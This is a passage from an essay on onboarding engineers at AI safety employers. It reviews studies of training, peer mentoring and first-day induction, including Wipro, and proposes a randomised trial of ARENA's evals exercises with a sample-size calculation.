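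The agency was also unusually well placed to benefit from training because it had a fixed pay scale and only 14 of its 526 frontline workers left over the next few years. None of those 14 had been trained in the programme. A safety employer could easily lose a newly trained engineer to a rival. Its researchers may also need their managers' help with problems that nobody has solved, and no course will reduce that need.

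Trained workers at the agency began helping untrained colleagues too, although this barely changed the colleagues' scores. Espinosa and Stanton point out that workers who spend more time helping others can look less productive on individual measures even while the organisation benefits. A supervisor who judges the engineer only by the number of evals she finishes could underrate her contribution in this way.

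### Learning from colleagues

A new hire can also learn from colleagues without taking a course. Saouma, Stanton and colleagues (2020), in *Workplace Knowledge Flows*, tested two ways of getting sales workers to share what they knew. Some workers had structured meetings to seek advice from a randomly chosen partner. Their sales rose by more than 15% on average, and the gains lasted at least 20 weeks after the experiment ended. Other pairs got a bonus linked to their joint sales, but their gains soon faded. Workers paired with a high performer gained most from the meetings.

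The results suggest that colleagues were willing to share but people needed prompting to ask. A newcomer who worries about looking ignorant probably needs that prompting more than most. A half-hour meeting each week for ten weeks would take five hours of a mentor's time, or $750 at the hourly rate used earlier.

This seems to conflict with the Colombian findings, since managers there gained when workers asked them for less help. One way to reconcile the two is to separate questions a course could have answered from those only a colleague can. The engineer can learn what a scorer does from ARENA's exercises and use the weekly meeting to ask why the team stopped trusting one of its own scorers. Neither experiment sorted questions this way, so this is only a plausible reading.

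Sales workers can also test advice quickly. If a colleague suggests a new way to open a call, they can try it the same afternoon and see whether they sell more. Advice about which research question to pursue might take months to test. So the meetings would probably help a safety hire most with tools and internal code, where she can try a suggestion at once.

### The first day at Wipro

An outside course can't welcome a new hire to the team. Cable, Gino and Staats (2013), in *Breaking Them In or Revealing Their Best?*, varied one hour of the first day for call-centre recruits at Wipro, an Indian outsourcing company. One group of 96 heard how the job would let them express themselves, wrote about times when they had been at their best, and drew on this to introduce themselves to their future colleagues. Another group of 101 heard a senior leader and a star employee praise the company, then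 wrote about what made them proud to join it. A further 408 had the usual induction. All the recruits got the same skills training.

About seven months after the experiment began, the share of recruits who had left was 47.2% higher after the usual induction, and 26.7% higher after the session on company pride, than after the session on individual strengths. Wipro provided customer satisfaction scores for only one client. That client's customers were more satisfied with recruits from the strengths session than with those from the usual induction, but their satisfaction did not clearly differ between the two special sessions.

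This is a very large effect for one hour, a badge and two sweatshirts, and there are reasons to doubt its size. Wipro's recruits start in batches of 15 to 25, and Cable and colleagues assigned whole batches to each version but don't mention doing so at random. The 96 recruits in the strengths session made up only four to six batches, so one very good trainer could have noticeably affected the result. After adjusting for client, age, experience and other differences, they found that the odds of leaving were 250% higher in the pride session than in the strengths session. That is far more than the raw figures imply, probably because the groups served different mixes of clients.

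Gino lost her tenure and her job at Harvard in May 2025 after allegations of research misconduct, as GBH News' *In extremely rare move, Harvard revokes tenure and cuts ties* (2025) reports. On Many Co-Authors, a website where her collaborators explain who handled the data in their joint papers, Cable and Staats both say she wasn't involved in collecting the Wipro data. Cable adds that they have this data and have reproduced the results, but can't share it because of an agreement with the company. The paper also includes a laboratory experiment with 175 students, but Gino led its data collection and neither co-author has ever had the raw data, so it's safer to leave it out.

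Indian call centres commonly lose 50% to 70% of their staff each year, so a better first day has a lot of room to reduce turnover there. Safety employers probably lose far fewer people, and many of their hires already care about the work. But an hour spent on individual strengths is short enough to be worth trying. The engineer could describe how she caught payment fraud that every automatic check had missed, and her new colleagues might then think of her when an eval score looks suspiciously good.

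### Whether people use what they learn

Research on new employees covers many more kinds of job, but most of it is observational. *Newcomer Adjustment During Organizational Socialization* (Bauer et al., 2007) combined results from 70 samples of newcomers. People tended to do better and stay longer if they understood what the job required, felt able to do it, and felt accepted by their colleagues. An outside course can make an engineer more confident, but it can't teach her what her team expects, and she takes it with strangers rather than her colleagues. An employer that teaches borrowed materials to several of its own hires together could help with all three.

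Transfer of training is the extent to which people use on the job what they learned in a course. In *Transfer of Training* (2010), a meta-analysis of 89 studies, Blume and colleagues found more transfer among people who were able, conscientious and motivated, and in workplaces that supported the use of new skills. Motivation and the work environment mattered more for open skills, such as leadership, than for closed skills, such as using a piece of software. On an evals team, running Inspect is mostly a closed skill and interpreting an odd result is an open one. So the engineer may need more support from her supervisor to use what she learned in BlueDot's discussions than what she learned about Inspect.

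Some of these relationships are probably weaker than they look. Blume and colleagues found higher correlations when the same person reported the conditions and the use of training at the same time. Good performance may also lead supervisors to give more support.

Even so, supporting a hire who takes a course is easy. Before the engineer begins ARENA's evals exercises, her supervisor can tell her which eval she will work on afterwards, so that she knows what to look out for. The supervisor can then give her that eval the following week and review her first attempt with her. Practising soon afterwards should help because people forget skills they don't use. This is a reason to assign the exercises once she has started the job instead of during her notice period, when she might finish them two months before she needs them. A delay probably matters less for conceptual reading, since team discussions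 will soon remind her of it.

### A trial that employers could run

Several safety employers could jointly test an outside course by randomising whether each new hire takes it before or after a supervised starter task. Every hire would do both, and the employers would only have to change the order.

ARENA's evals exercises would suit this trial because a hire can start them on any day. The six-day version of BlueDot Impact's technical course is short enough too, but its monthly start dates and admissions process would make it harder to use. Hires who had already done ARENA's exercises couldn't take part.

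The engineer spends her first two days setting up accounts and learning the security rules. If she draws "course first", she spends seven working days on the exercises and then ten on the starter task. If she draws "task first", she reverses the order. Either way, she finishes on her nineteenth working day. For the task, she rewords the instructions in an existing eval, runs both versions on a publicly available model and writes a two-page report. Because the model is public, someone at another employer can read the report.

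A researcher outside the participating employers should hold the random list and reveal each hire's group only after the hire has agreed to take part. Otherwise a manager who believes in the course might put the most promising people in the "course first" group. Each employer should have about equal numbers in the two groups, so a difference between employers doesn't look like an effect of the course. Randomising individuals avoids the problem at Wipro, where each group consisted of a few batches.

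The main measure would be the hours a mentor spends helping with the starter task. Mentors could keep a short diary, and the employer could check it against the number of messages between mentor and hire, much as Espinosa and Stanton did with email. A senior engineer at another employer would grade the report without knowing the order. Supervisors would rate each hire at three months.

The number of hires needed in each group, *n*, depends on how much mentor time varies between hires (the standard deviation, σ) and the smallest difference worth detecting (δ). For an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level:

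*n* = 15.7 × σ² ÷ δ²

Suppose mentor time has a standard deviation of four hours. Detecting a three-hour difference would take 28 hires in each group, or 56 in total, which eight employers could supply if each made seven hires. Detecting a two-hour difference would take 126 hires in total, probably too many for a single year.

During the starter task, only half the hires have done the exercises, so the comparison shows how much the exercises help with a first assignment. The blind marking matters because mentors would know who had done the exercises and might give more help to those who hadn't. By three months everyone has done both, so a difference in supervisors' ratings would be evidence about the effect of order alone. If the "task first" group did better, hires may get more out of the exercises once they have seen what the job involves.

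The trial might also show that the exercises save very little time at first. If they cut a mentor's help from ten hours to seven, they save $450 at the earlier rates but cost $3,900 in paid time. Savings in later work would have to make up the difference, and the trial can't measure those because everyone has done the exercises by the end of the first month. Employers could measure them by making half the hires wait three months to do the exercises, though some of those hires would probably look at them anyway.

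A different design would test whether teaching adds anything to the materials. In *Developing Math Talent Worldwide*, Agarwal and Gaule (2026) randomly assigned 620 gifted students from 44 countries to either an 18-week course in advanced combinatorics or independent study with equivalent materials. Safety employers could run a smaller version by randomly giving half their hires an hour a day with a mentor during the exercises while the others work alone. If both groups did equally well on the starter task, employers could reserve mentors' time for the internal code and the first real eval.
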